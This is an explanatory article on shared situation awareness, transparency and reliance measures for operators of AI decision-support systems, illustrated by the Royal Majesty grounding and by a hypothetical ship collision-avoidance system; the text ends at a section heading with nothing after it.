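# Shared situation awareness and explainability in operator interfaces for AI decision support

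## What it means for an operator and an AI system to share a picture of the situation

Shared situation awareness is an idea from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In AI decision support, an operator is the person who uses or supervises the AI system during live work and can act on, change or reject its output. The operator and the system share awareness to the degree that they have the same grasp of what both need to know. An interface can help by showing what the system is doing and what it predicts will happen, or by explaining why it produced a particular output. Shared awareness matters wherever AI systems recommend actions or carry them out under supervision, such as on ships, in aircraft, in power plants, on hospital wards and in military command.

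The difficulty is older than machine learning, and one of its best-documented cases involves a conventional autopilot.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were about 17 miles further east, in the shipping lane. The accident injured nobody, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose cable.

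The autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The receiver then fell back on dead reckoning, advancing the last known position using the ship's compass heading and measured speed. This estimate didn't account for drift, so while an east-northeasterly wind slowly pushed the ship to the west-southwest, the position the autopilot was using stayed on the track.

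The autopilot checked for bad position data by comparing the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate, and it sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the satellite signal had gone, both positions came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm stayed silent. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot had not been programmed to read that mark. Its manufacturer had expected a failed GPS receiver to send empty fields or a position that stopped changing.

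That left the crew with a one-second chirp and two small abbreviations, SOL and DR, on a screen about three inches high in the chart room behind the main console. The receiver could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer never connected one. The officers read coordinates off that screen every hour to plot the ship's position on a paper chart, and all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. The plotting copied the error onto paper, although it looked like an independent check. A second receiver, which used land-based Loran-C radio stations, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

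| Time | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:52 | The receiver chirps and shows SOL and DR | No officer notices |
| 10 June, 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appears where the chief officer expects the buoy at the entrance to the lane; glare hides it from view | He takes it for that buoy. It was probably another, about 17 miles to the west |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing |
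| By 21:45 | The next buoy in the lane fails to appear | He tells the master that he has seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | He acknowledges the report and does nothing |
| 22:25 | The ship grounds | |

The error lasted about 33 and a half hours from the first loss of signal. The NTSB gives a figure of more than 34 hours, apparently counting from departure. A depth alarm might have given 40 minutes' warning, but it was set to zero metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual three. The second officer later said he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display". In its finding of probable cause, it cited their overreliance on the automation, their poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on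 the cues.

### Awareness, shared awareness and mental models

Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave situation awareness its standard definition in 1988. The definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee that Endsley chaired, builds on this definition.

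The levels distinguish failures that look alike from outside. The officers failed at level 1 when they overlooked the letters DR. The failure with the red lights was at level 2. The lookouts saw the lights and the second officer heard their reports, but he did not work out that the ship was outside the lane, from which the lights were normally out of sight. Level 3 was then almost certain to fail, because a path projected from a position that was wrong by 17 miles would run through safe water.

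A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works, as distinct from awareness of its current state. The officers of the Royal Majesty knew what SOL and DR meant, and they had long experience of brief GPS dropouts, during which the map on the radar screen jumped about and the position alarm usually went off. They had apparently learned from this to expect obvious signs whenever GPS data was bad. The NTSB thought they probably did not know the alarm's limitation, so their mental model did not include a failure without those signs, and they had little reason to check for one.

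For groups, the National Academies use two further terms of Endsley's. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. The bridge team fell short here even where individuals had good information: the lookouts had seen the lights, the master needed to know, and nobody told him. Shared situation awareness is narrower, and covers only the matters that two or more members need in common. On those, it is the degree to which they have the same awareness. (Some researchers prefer "common ground", a term from the study of conversation, but others have found it hard to apply and short of measures.)

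The definition of shared awareness does not require the shared picture to be true. The officers agreed with one another about the ship's position, and their belief matched the chart, the map display and the autopilot. But they did not know that the position no longer came from satellites, and an interface that showed only the level of agreement would have reassured them further. Agreement between operator and system is useful when at least one of them has an independent source of information about the world, and when conflicts between them become visible.

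### What "awareness" means for a machine

A navigator on the bridge of a cargo ship at night might be supervising a collision-avoidance system. The system tracks other vessels by radar and by AIS, the transponder signals that broadcast a ship's identity, position and speed. It predicts how close each vessel will pass and calculates course changes. The system is reliably tracking a tanker that is crossing from the right. Further to the right, the navigator can see the lights of a small wooden fishing boat that has no transponder and that the radar has not detected.

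Calling such a system "aware" of the tanker means that it keeps an up-to-date internal estimate of the tanker. The National Academies apply the word to four kinds of content. The first is the situation, which here is a list of vessels with their positions, speeds and predicted paths. The second is the task, which includes the current goal, the plan, the mode and who is responsible for what. The system may also keep an estimate of its teammate, such as whether the navigator is at the console or has answered the last alert, and of itself, meaning how well its sensors are working and whether it can handle the conditions. The committee adds that "self-awareness" in this sense covers only the tracking of performance and capabilities and does not imply consciousness. The other three kinds of awareness can be read in the same limited way.

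By this list, the autopilot on the Royal Majesty had an estimate of the world and of its task. Its estimate of itself consisted of one comparison, which became useless when both inputs came from the same instruments. The investigation does not describe the autopilot having any estimate of the crew.

The navigator and the collision-avoidance system also have different gaps in their pictures of the situation. The fishing boat is missing from the system's list. The navigator knows about the boat but may not know that the list omits it. If the system now turns the ship right to pass behind the tanker, as the rules for crossing ships would normally suggest, it may steer towards the boat. A display that made the missing track obvious before the turn began would help the navigator. The National Academies expect such mismatches to be common, because people and AI systems take in information through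 different sensors and interpret it with different models.

The operator and the AI system have to share only the information that both need, and the hard part of the design is identifying it. The navigator, for example, has no use for every raw radar echo, and the system can work without next week's passage plan.

### Display transparency, explanation and the clock

An interface can inform an operator about an AI system in two ways, which the National Academies call display transparency and explainability. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of situation awareness. Explainability provides the logic, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation, mostly in retrospect. For example, a display on a ship's bridge provides transparency when it shows the tracked vessels, the planned turn and the predicted passing distance.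 It would be giving an explanation if it stated that the system chose a right turn because a left turn would have crossed the tanker's bow.

In a conference talk, *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) listed what operators need to understand: what the system knows and doesn't know about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will do in the near future, and whether it can handle the conditions coming up or the operator should step in. The list contains only one "why" question, so an explanation could answer it perfectly and leave the others open.

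The two types overlap somewhat. An explanation can arrive with a recommendation, before the operator has decided anything, and a live display can include reasons. It is often more useful to ask how long the operator has to read. Two ships closing at a combined 30 knots cover a mile every two minutes. With the tanker 10 miles away, the navigator has 20 minutes, enough to ask why the system prefers a right turn and to look into the alternatives. At two miles, only four minutes are left and the turn itself will take up part of them, so the navigator has time to take in only a line on the chart and perhaps a number.

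The National Academies report draws the same conclusion and presents it as the committee's opinion. In time-limited work, decisions will rest mainly on real-time display transparency, while explanations will mainly improve the operator's mental model for later decisions. When the operator has time to absorb an explanation, both can affect the decision at hand. Systems that learn make both more necessary, because the operator's mental model goes out of date when the system changes. Endsley pointed out that updates may come monthly, weekly or even daily, so a single round of training will not be enough.

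Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher cited in the report, expects people in demanding military settings to be too overloaded to review a system's performance while it acts. He thinks they have to gain that understanding beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee leaves the question open and asks for research on which information operators need at which time. The Royal Majesty case cannot settle it, because the ship's officers had more than a day to read two letters. Time pressure limits what operators can absorb, but the officers' failure to notice the letters shows that operators can also miss information when they have plenty of time.

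### Three working arrangements

How much the operator has to know, and how soon, depends on who acts.

When the operator judges proposals, nothing happens until the operator accepts one. For example, a collision-avoidance system suggests a turn of 20 degrees, and the navigator orders it, changes it or ignores it. The navigator has to compare the proposal with the situation, so the system's reasons are useful, and the navigator at least partly sets the pace.

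When the operator supervises with the power to intervene, the system acts unless someone stops it. On a ship, for example, the system makes the turn while the navigator watches and can take the helm. The National Academies call this supervisory control, in which the operator sets the goals, monitors the operation, diagnoses difficulties and steps in when something goes wrong. The display must show the system's next action early enough for the operator to stop it.

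In the remaining arrangement, the operator only monitors the system, which works too fast, or on too much data, for anyone to catch an individual error before it takes effect. The usual example is defence against cyberattacks, and at sea it might be a system that makes a last-second swerve. The operator can still switch the system off afterwards or change its settings, and needs to see patterns in its behaviour over time more than the reasons for each action.

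The usual terms for these arrangements can mislead because sources define them differently. *Beyond Levels of Automation* uses "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" for degrees of human involvement and control. In arguments over military weapons, "on the loop" often means that a supervisor can still veto an action. The National Academies define on-the-loop control more narrowly, as work in which nobody expects people to intervene before an error occurs. Their glossary defines "out of the loop" as a performance problem in which people who work with automation tend to be slower to notice that something is wrong and then slower to understand it.

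Researchers have also graded such arrangements on scales of "levels of automation". The National Academies report the criticism that these scales fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. They also report David Kaber and Endsley's reply that levels can change during operation and that designers have to decide who does what in any case. For example, a ship may pass through all three arrangements in one night, with the system proposing turns in a crowded strait and making them by itself in open water.

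### Why better automation hides its failures

The autopilot manual on the Royal Majesty described the navigator's role as that of an overseer and warned that the navigator might lose interest in overseeing the system if it performed faultlessly. As a remedy, the manufacturer proposed further automation to supervise the navigation in the navigator's place.

Decades of research support the warning. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) described how, as automation advances, the operator's contribution becomes more crucial but the operator is less likely to have the manual skill to make it. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found that more automation improves performance when the system works normally and may worsen it when the automation fails, a pattern they and others call the lumberjack effect. Endsley's "automation conundrum", as the National Academies describe it, is that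 the more reliable and robust the automation, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

Several causes work together. People install automation partly so that operators can do other tasks, which then take up some of their attention. A person watching a display gathers less information about where the ship is going than a person steering it. Operators also have good reason to trust a reliable system and few chances to learn what its failures look like. The GPS on the Royal Majesty had served well for about three and a half years. The signal of a failure may also be easy to miss. People are most likely to overlook events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their gaze. The letters DR were small, and the officers could not easily see them from the main console. But the letters were not rare. They had appeared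 in every brief GPS dropout, and the NTSB suggests that the officers had perhaps learned to disregard them.

More reliable automation can still improve safety even if it makes operators less watchful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system fails on one voyage in 100 and its operators catch 90 per cent of the failures. One voyage in 1,000 then has an uncaught failure. If the system becomes ten times as reliable but its operators, now less watchful, catch only 30 per cent of failures, uncaught failures drop to 0.7 per 1,000 voyages. The ship is safer, but a tenfold gain in reliability has reduced uncaught failures by less than a third, and the crew will probably be unprepared when a failure does occur.

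In the studies the National Academies reviewed, intermediate levels of automation, which keep the operator partly involved, gave people better situation awareness than full automation, but generally did not remove the deficit in awareness. The committee also says that greater transparency helps only once the operator is attending to the system, so an interface for a reliable system also has to draw attention to unusual cases.

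### Does the concept explain anything?

Researchers have argued about the concept of situation awareness for most of its history. One complaint is that it produces circular explanations. The second officer is said to have ignored the red lights because he had lost situation awareness, but the evidence that he had lost it is that he ignored the red lights. John Flach raised this worry in 1995. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that the field of human factors was prone to using many such terms, which replace one label with another and are hard to prove wrong.

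The grounding gives the critics some support. The NTSB cites Endsley's definition when it recommends better training, but its account of the accident does not need the term. The causes it lists include a cable, an unread data mark, an unconnected alarm, a badly placed screen and habits on the bridge. Listing "loss of situation awareness" as another cause would explain nothing more. The three levels are more useful for sorting the failures, because a better alarm helps with a missed symbol but does little for a light that someone has seen and misread.

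A second group of critics accepts the term but disagrees about where awareness resides. Neville Stanton and colleagues argued in 2006 that it belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, and that team members need compatible pieces of a picture more than identical copies of it. On this view, the bridge of the Royal Majesty had the vital information, since the GPS receiver had marked its data as invalid, but it never reached anyone who could use it.

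In 2015, Endsley replied to critics who charged that situation awareness was a circular concept. She argued that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, and that people with good awareness may still perform badly, so the link between the two can be tested. Her later meta-analysis, which the National Academies cite, found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This answers the charge of circularity if the measures are independent of the outcome, which depends on how the experimenters take them. An accident report that infers lost awareness from the accident alone is still circular.

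Endsley responds to the whole-system view by holding that people have awareness and devices have information. Her definition of team awareness already requires the information to reach the member who needs it. The two views have since moved closer, at least in vocabulary, because a committee she chaired describes AI systems as having their own awareness. A designer can use both ideas by asking whether the fact exists anywhere on the bridge and then whether the navigator has it.

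*'Human-AI Teaming'*, a review of the National Academies report, also notes that a shared mental model suggests aligned goals, and that the committee itself finds the meaning of goal alignment unclear. The review's example is a joint operation in which ground soldiers must secure a position and pilots must destroy a target. These goals are compatible until the enemy abandons the target, and then both change. The navigator and the collision-avoidance system can also have different goals. Even when both have the same position and speed for every vessel, including the fishing boat, the system may recommend a different turn from the one the navigator prefers, because it is maximising the distance to the nearest ship while the navigator is also considering the shallow water to the right.

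## Measuring whether operator and system hold the same picture

To measure situation awareness independently of the outcome, researchers usually ask the operator questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. This requires a simulator or some other record of what was true at the time. The experimenter also has to decide when to ask and whether the operator may look at the displays while answering.

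### Three ways of asking

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) interrupts the task to test the navigator's awareness. The experimenter first analyses the navigator's job and writes questions about the awareness it requires at all three levels. During the run, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The navigator then answers from memory, saying for example where the tanker is (level 1), which of the two ships has to give way (level 2) and how close they will pass if neither turns (level 3). The simulation then resumes until the next freeze. The experimenter marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the simulator's record or, where the question calls for judgement, with the answer of an expert who had full information.

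The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The navigator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. The experimenter then asks the question and records the answer and how long it took. A navigator who has the tanker's passing distance in mind, or knows exactly where to find it, will answer faster than one who has to search.

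The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Salmon and colleagues, in *Situation awareness measurement*, credit to a 1990 paper by Taylor, has no right answers. After the run, the navigator rates ten items on a seven-point scale. The items form three groups: the demands on attention (D), the attention the navigator could supply (S) and the navigator's understanding of the situation (U). The score is

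SA = U − (D − S)

so it rises with understanding and falls when demand outgrows supply. Nobody has to write questions or stop anything, so SART is cheap and works on a real bridge. But the second officer of the Royal Majesty would probably have rated his understanding highly a few minutes before the grounding.

### How well the measures work

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, reports the results of two meta-analyses in which Endsley compared the measures. Her 2021 meta-analysis covered studies in which researchers had expected a difference in awareness, for example between two displays, and counted how often the measure detected it. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64 per cent of the studies that used it. SAGAT's rate was 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, enough participants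 and separate scores for each level or question.

These percentages assume that the expected differences were real. If two displays are equally good, a study that finds no difference between them has measured correctly, but it still counts against the measure. Journals also prefer positive results, which would push the percentages up. Both problems affect SPAM as well as SAGAT, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence than either figure alone, although they come from different sets of studies. The comparison was also made by the person who developed SAGAT, which is a possible source of bias.

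Blanking the screens may make SAGAT a test of memory, although Endsley found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. The questions may also disturb the task. None of 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or workload, while 6 of 15 found such harm from SPAM. However, one study in the construction industry found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. Reviewers disagree partly because some use "intrusive" to mean an effect on performance in a simulator, and others use it to mean disruption of real work. Pausing the task for SAGAT is impossible on a real ship in a busy strait, for example. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that people who test military systems under realistic conditions have no single standard method for quantifying awareness.

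Another weakness of SPAM is that the operator can postpone a question until things are quiet, so the answers over-represent easy moments. Its scores also correlate with workload. But unlike SAGAT, SPAM gives credit for knowing where to look. This is part of doing the job well, since a navigator on watch has the displays available.

There is little evidence on the reliability of any of these measures, meaning whether they give consistent results. One study of nursing students reported Cronbach's alpha values for SAGAT between 0.373 and 0.723. This statistic shows how closely the answers to different questions are related, and researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum. A low value is less of a concern here than for a personality test, since a navigator can know the tanker's speed without knowing the depth of water. *Measuring Situation Awareness* identified 38 tools and found limited evidence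 for most of them. It recommends SAGAT as current best practice.

Self-ratings did much worse. In Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, some studies found moderate correlations between SART and the question-based measures, but most found no statistically significant ones. She argues that self-ratings reflect workload and people's confidence in their awareness more than awareness itself. One study tested this almost directly, using a method that scores the accuracy of each answer and also asks how confident the operator is in it. SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. This is only one study, but if its result holds, SART could badly mislead designers, because a display that made operators more confident in a false picture would score better. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a run that went well, even if they were lucky.

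Researchers disagree about how strongly awareness scores predict performance. Endsley's count of 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance establishes that the two are often linked, but not how strongly. *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022) averaged 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness, and found a correlation of 0.26. This means that differences in awareness account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The plausible range for a single effect ran from −0.15 to 0.60. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate. In either case, an experimenter who finds that a display improved the navigator's awareness still has to check whether it improved the navigator's decisions.

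### Workload and gaze

Mental workload needs its own measure. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) points out that extra information about a system may take effort to read. It may also save the operator the effort of working out what the system is doing. The most familiar measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Another method is to add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If the operator responds more slowly, the main task is probably leaving less spare capacity. Eye trackers can continuously record pupil size without questioning the operator. Pupil size tends to increase with mental effort but also changes with the lighting.

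Some researchers also use eye tracking to estimate awareness. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, a review by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, includes ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it. Four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. Gaze is evidence of level 1 awareness at most, and only weak evidence, because people can look straight at a screen and miss what matters, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did.

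Awareness can change with workload, which is a reason to record both. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task.

### Scoring two pictures against the truth

SAGAT and SPAM each score one person's situation awareness. To score shared awareness, the experimenter asks both parties the same questions at the same moment and compares their answers with each other and with the truth. The test should include only questions about information that both parties need. The comparison with the truth is essential because, according to Saner and colleagues (2009) in *Measuring and predicting shared situation awareness in military teams*, military teams need a common understanding that is also accurate.

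Suppose the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks the navigator and the collision-avoidance system ten questions, with these invented results:

| Navigator | System | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer | 1 |

The navigator and the system agree on 7 of the 10 questions, but they make the same mistake on one of those, so their accurate shared awareness is 6 of 10. Individually, the navigator answers 8 questions correctly and the system 7.

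On the three questions where the navigator and the system differ, one of them is right, and a good interface could show the conflict. The question they both got wrong is more dangerous because nothing prompts either of them to check the answer. If both pictures show the tanker passing a mile behind the ship when it will in fact pass ahead, the system will plan on that basis and the navigator will approve the plan. Comparing the two pictures will not reveal the mistake, which is also why the position alarm on the Royal Majesty did not sound.

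Measuring agreement alone can therefore make a bad display look good. If a display is so persuasive that the navigator adopts the system's answer to every question, agreement rises from 7 to 10. Accurate shared awareness also rises, from 6 to 7, because the navigator now gets right the one question that only the system had right. But the navigator's own score drops from 8 to 7, and shared mistakes rise from 1 to 3. An experimenter who reported only agreement and accurate shared awareness would call the display a success. Reporting the full table, before and after, requires no extra data.

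The count also gives every question equal weight, even though a shared mistake about the fishing boat could sink it and one about the tanker's name would do no harm. The experimenter should therefore mark in advance which questions are critical to safety. Some agreement will also occur by chance, since two parties who guess at yes-or-no questions will agree on about half of them.

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis found that, in human teams, shared awareness calculated from SAGAT answers predicted team performance. The National Academies consider the measures developed for human teams applicable to teams of people and AI systems, but in 2022 they still listed how to improve shared awareness between people and AI systems, and how much of it a given task requires, as research gaps. The four groups of tools in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (self-ratings, observers' ratings, questions and physiological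 signals) were all designed for people.

The experimenter has to get an AI system's answers some other way. If a collision-avoidance system keeps an explicit list of vessels, the experimenter can read its log to find the position, speed and predicted passing distance it was using at the moment of the freeze. The fishing boat is not on the list, so the system's count of vessels within two miles is one too low. Level 2 answers are harder to get. If the software has no variable for which ship must give way, the experimenter has to infer an answer from the planned manoeuvre or record that there is none. A system that learned to map camera images directly to rudder commands may have no list to read.

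Comparing answers about the sea also misses part of what the navigator needs to know, such as whether the system has detected the fishing boat. The test should include questions about the system itself: which vessels it is tracking, what it will do next, and whether its data are valid. The National Academies' list of what people should know about an AI system includes all three. Evaluators can score the navigator's answers against the system's log. Wrong answers can reveal errors that the table above would miss, since a navigator may understand the situation at sea and still misunderstand the system.

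### Two rates of reliance

When the system gives advice, the experimenter can also measure what the operator does with it. Max Schemmer and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), proposed two rates for this. The operator first makes a judgement alone, then sees the advice, then makes a final decision. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the operator corrects a wrong first judgement after right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a right first judgement survives wrong advice. As formulas:

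Relative AI reliance = (wrong at first, right advice, right at the end) ÷ (all cases wrong at first with right advice)

Relative self-reliance = (right at first, wrong advice, right at the end) ÷ (all cases right at first with wrong advice)

A low value of the first indicates underreliance, which is rejecting the system's output when it is right. A low value of the second indicates overreliance, accepting the output when it is wrong. Take 100 simulated encounters, again with invented numbers:

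| First judgement | Advice | Cases | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent, and relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10, or 40 per cent. The navigator was right 70 times alone and 79 times with the advice, so the advice helped. But the advice was right 80 times, so a navigator who always followed it would have done slightly better.

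Suppose each piece of advice now comes with an explanation, and the navigator corrects 18 of the 20 mistakes but resists wrong advice only 2 times in 10. The total rises to 80, but the two rates show that the navigator has become more compliant in general and is no better at telling right advice from wrong. If following wrong advice can cause a collision while rejecting right advice usually means a longer detour, the explanation has made the ship less safe despite the higher total.

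Neither rate includes the last row of the table, which covers cases where navigator and system are both wrong. Like a measure of agreement, the rates therefore miss shared errors, and they would not show the benefit of an interface that prompted the navigator to catch some of them. This is a reason to report the rates alongside final accuracy rather than in place of it.

Trust ratings do not measure whether operators accept right advice and reject wrong advice. A navigator who accepts all advice has a relative AI reliance of 100 per cent and a relative self-reliance of zero, while one who accepts all the right advice and rejects all the wrong advice has 100 per cent on both. Both navigators might well rate their trust in the system at 6 out of 7. A rise in trust is an improvement only if the operator trusted the system too little before, which the questionnaire cannot establish. Satisfaction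 ratings have the same weakness as SART, because people can be pleased with a display that has misled them. Trust and satisfaction ratings are still worth collecting, if only because operators may switch off a system they dislike.

Both rates are hard to measure in practice. Reliable systems give very little wrong advice to test with. If the system is wrong once in 100 encounters and the navigator's first judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the system, then 1,000 encounters yield about seven cases for measuring relative self-reliance. Experimenters therefore plant errors, but operators who meet many errors in an afternoon may become warier than they would be after a year without any. Asking for a first judgement also changes the task, because it makes the navigator think the problem through before the advice arrives, which many would not do on watch. When the system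 steers by itself under supervision, there is often no first judgement to record. The closest substitute is to count how many wrong manoeuvres the navigator stops in time and how many right ones the navigator leaves alone.

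## Showing what the system is doing, why, and what it expects next

Researchers testing whether display transparency helps have most often used the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to decide what a more transparent screen contains. Jessie Chen and colleagues published the model at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014, using "agent" to mean the AI system. Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used SAT.

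The model lists what a system has to show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The table applies the model to the encounter with the tanker, using invented numbers.

| Level | What the system shows | What this adds to the navigator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | The tanker's track, the goal of keeping clear of it, and a dotted line for a turn of 20 degrees to the right |
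| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | A note that the ship must give way to a vessel crossing from its right, that a left turn would cross the tanker's bow, and that shallow water rules out a turn of more than 35 degrees |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success and any uncertainty | Both ships' predicted positions every five minutes, a passing distance of 1.1 miles, give or take 0.3, and the assumption that the tanker holds its course and speed |

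Endsley's levels build on one another, since nobody can project the path of a ship they have not noticed. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes the levels of the SAT model as independent, so a designer can show one without another. The original SAT paper suggested that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. With the tanker two miles away, the navigator would see the dotted line and the passing distance, but not the note about the rules. However, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) noted that nobody had tested this suggestion. The experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed provide little evidence about it, because they all added information cumulatively, so a screen with projections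 normally showed the reasons too.

The model also covers only information the system has. In the tanker encounter, none of the three levels would include the fishing boat, because the system has not detected it. The navigator could still work out that the boat is missing if the screen marks every vessel the system is tracking. Van de Merwe and colleagues sketch a similar display for an anti-collision system. It would draw a box around each detected object, show its type and collision risk, and highlight the best of several possible manoeuvres. A box around the tanker but not the boat's lights would usefully warn the navigator that the system had missed the boat. A level 3 projection could do harm here, because it would show a path through water that looks empty.

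In 2018, Chen and colleagues revised the model for systems that work more like teammates. Information now flows in both directions, so the operator can also give the system goals, reasons and predictions, and each side can see who is responsible for which task. Suppose the collision-avoidance system rejects a wide turn because it would make the ship late, but the port has since postponed the ship's arrival. If the screen lists the arrival time among the system's reasons, the navigator can tell the system to drop that reason. The revised model also links the levels in loops. A new plan changes the reasons and expected outcomes, and if an expected outcome doesn't occur, the system plans again. The screen therefore has to update all three levels together, or the navigator may read a passing distance from the previous plan.

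### Choosing between two plans

The strongest evidence for the model comes from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through simulated missions. For each mission, the AI system recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The students had to compare the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan, and sometimes the alternative was better.

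Each student used three versions of the screen. The simplest showed only the plans. The next added the system's reasons, as text and as a chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also showed uncertainty, for example by stating that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown and making the matching wedge and vehicle icon partly transparent.

Bhaskara reports the results for the two fuller screens and how far they improved on the simplest one, from which its approximate results follow:

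| The screen shows | Students accept a right recommendation | Students reject a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing reasons reduced both underreliance and overreliance. Also showing uncertainty barely changed how often students accepted right recommendations, but it cut their acceptance of wrong ones from 33 to 19 per cent. Response times and workload ratings did not differ between the screens.

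However, the task favoured transparency because the information supporting the system's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. A student who read it carefully could therefore discover the mistake. The collision-avoidance system might also choose badly from accurate information, for instance by giving too much weight to saving fuel, and the experiment suggests that a fuller screen would help the navigator notice. The experiment did not test what happens when the reasons are based on the same faulty information as the recommendation, as they would be if the system had missed the fishing boat.

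Stowers and colleagues, who published their full results in 2020, ran a similar experiment but left out the screen that showed only the plans and separated projections from uncertainty. The simplest screen showed reasons, the next added predictions such as which vehicle would arrive first, and the fullest added what was uncertain and what the system had assumed about it. In one mission, for example, the length of a search was uncertain, and the system assumed that the vehicles would find the man quickly. Operators can check an assumption stated this way. A navigator who reads that the system assumes the tanker will hold its course can look for signs that it is starting to turn.

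Performance was again best with the fullest screen, and workload did not increase. But the students took longer to decide, and Chen and colleagues suggest they spent the extra time reading. Stowers and colleagues had also moved the extra information from the map to a separate area below it, which may have contributed to the delay. The fullest screen also received the lowest usability ratings in an early report from 2016, though that report did not give the statistical significance of its results. The extra seconds would matter little to a navigator at 10 miles, but perhaps a good deal at two miles.

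### When one more detail removes the benefit

Wright and colleagues ran two experiments that tested the effect of showing reasons in a busier task. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated environment while watching for threats and answering messages. An AI system called RoboLeader sometimes recommended changing the route. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and others saw both the reason and the age of the report it was based on, such as one hour.

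In the first experiment, participants had no information of their own about the new route. Those who saw only the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw no reason, and their workload ratings were no higher. Participants who also saw the age of the report accepted about as many wrong recommendations as those who saw no reason. Chen and colleagues think the age was ambiguous. If a report of fog is an hour old, the fog may have lifted, or the route may have become worse.

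Participants who saw only the reason performed best but trusted RoboLeader least. Their caution was justified. Those who also saw the age of the report trusted RoboLeader more but performed worse, so an experimenter relying only on trust ratings would have chosen the wrong screen.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and reasons no longer helped. They seemed to harm the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency, while other participants were less affected. Reasons may therefore be most useful when they tell operators something they can't already see. A navigator who can clearly see the tanker gains little from a note that it is crossing from the right, but a note about the shallow-water limit could be more useful if the chart is on another screen.

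### What the squad robot tests measured

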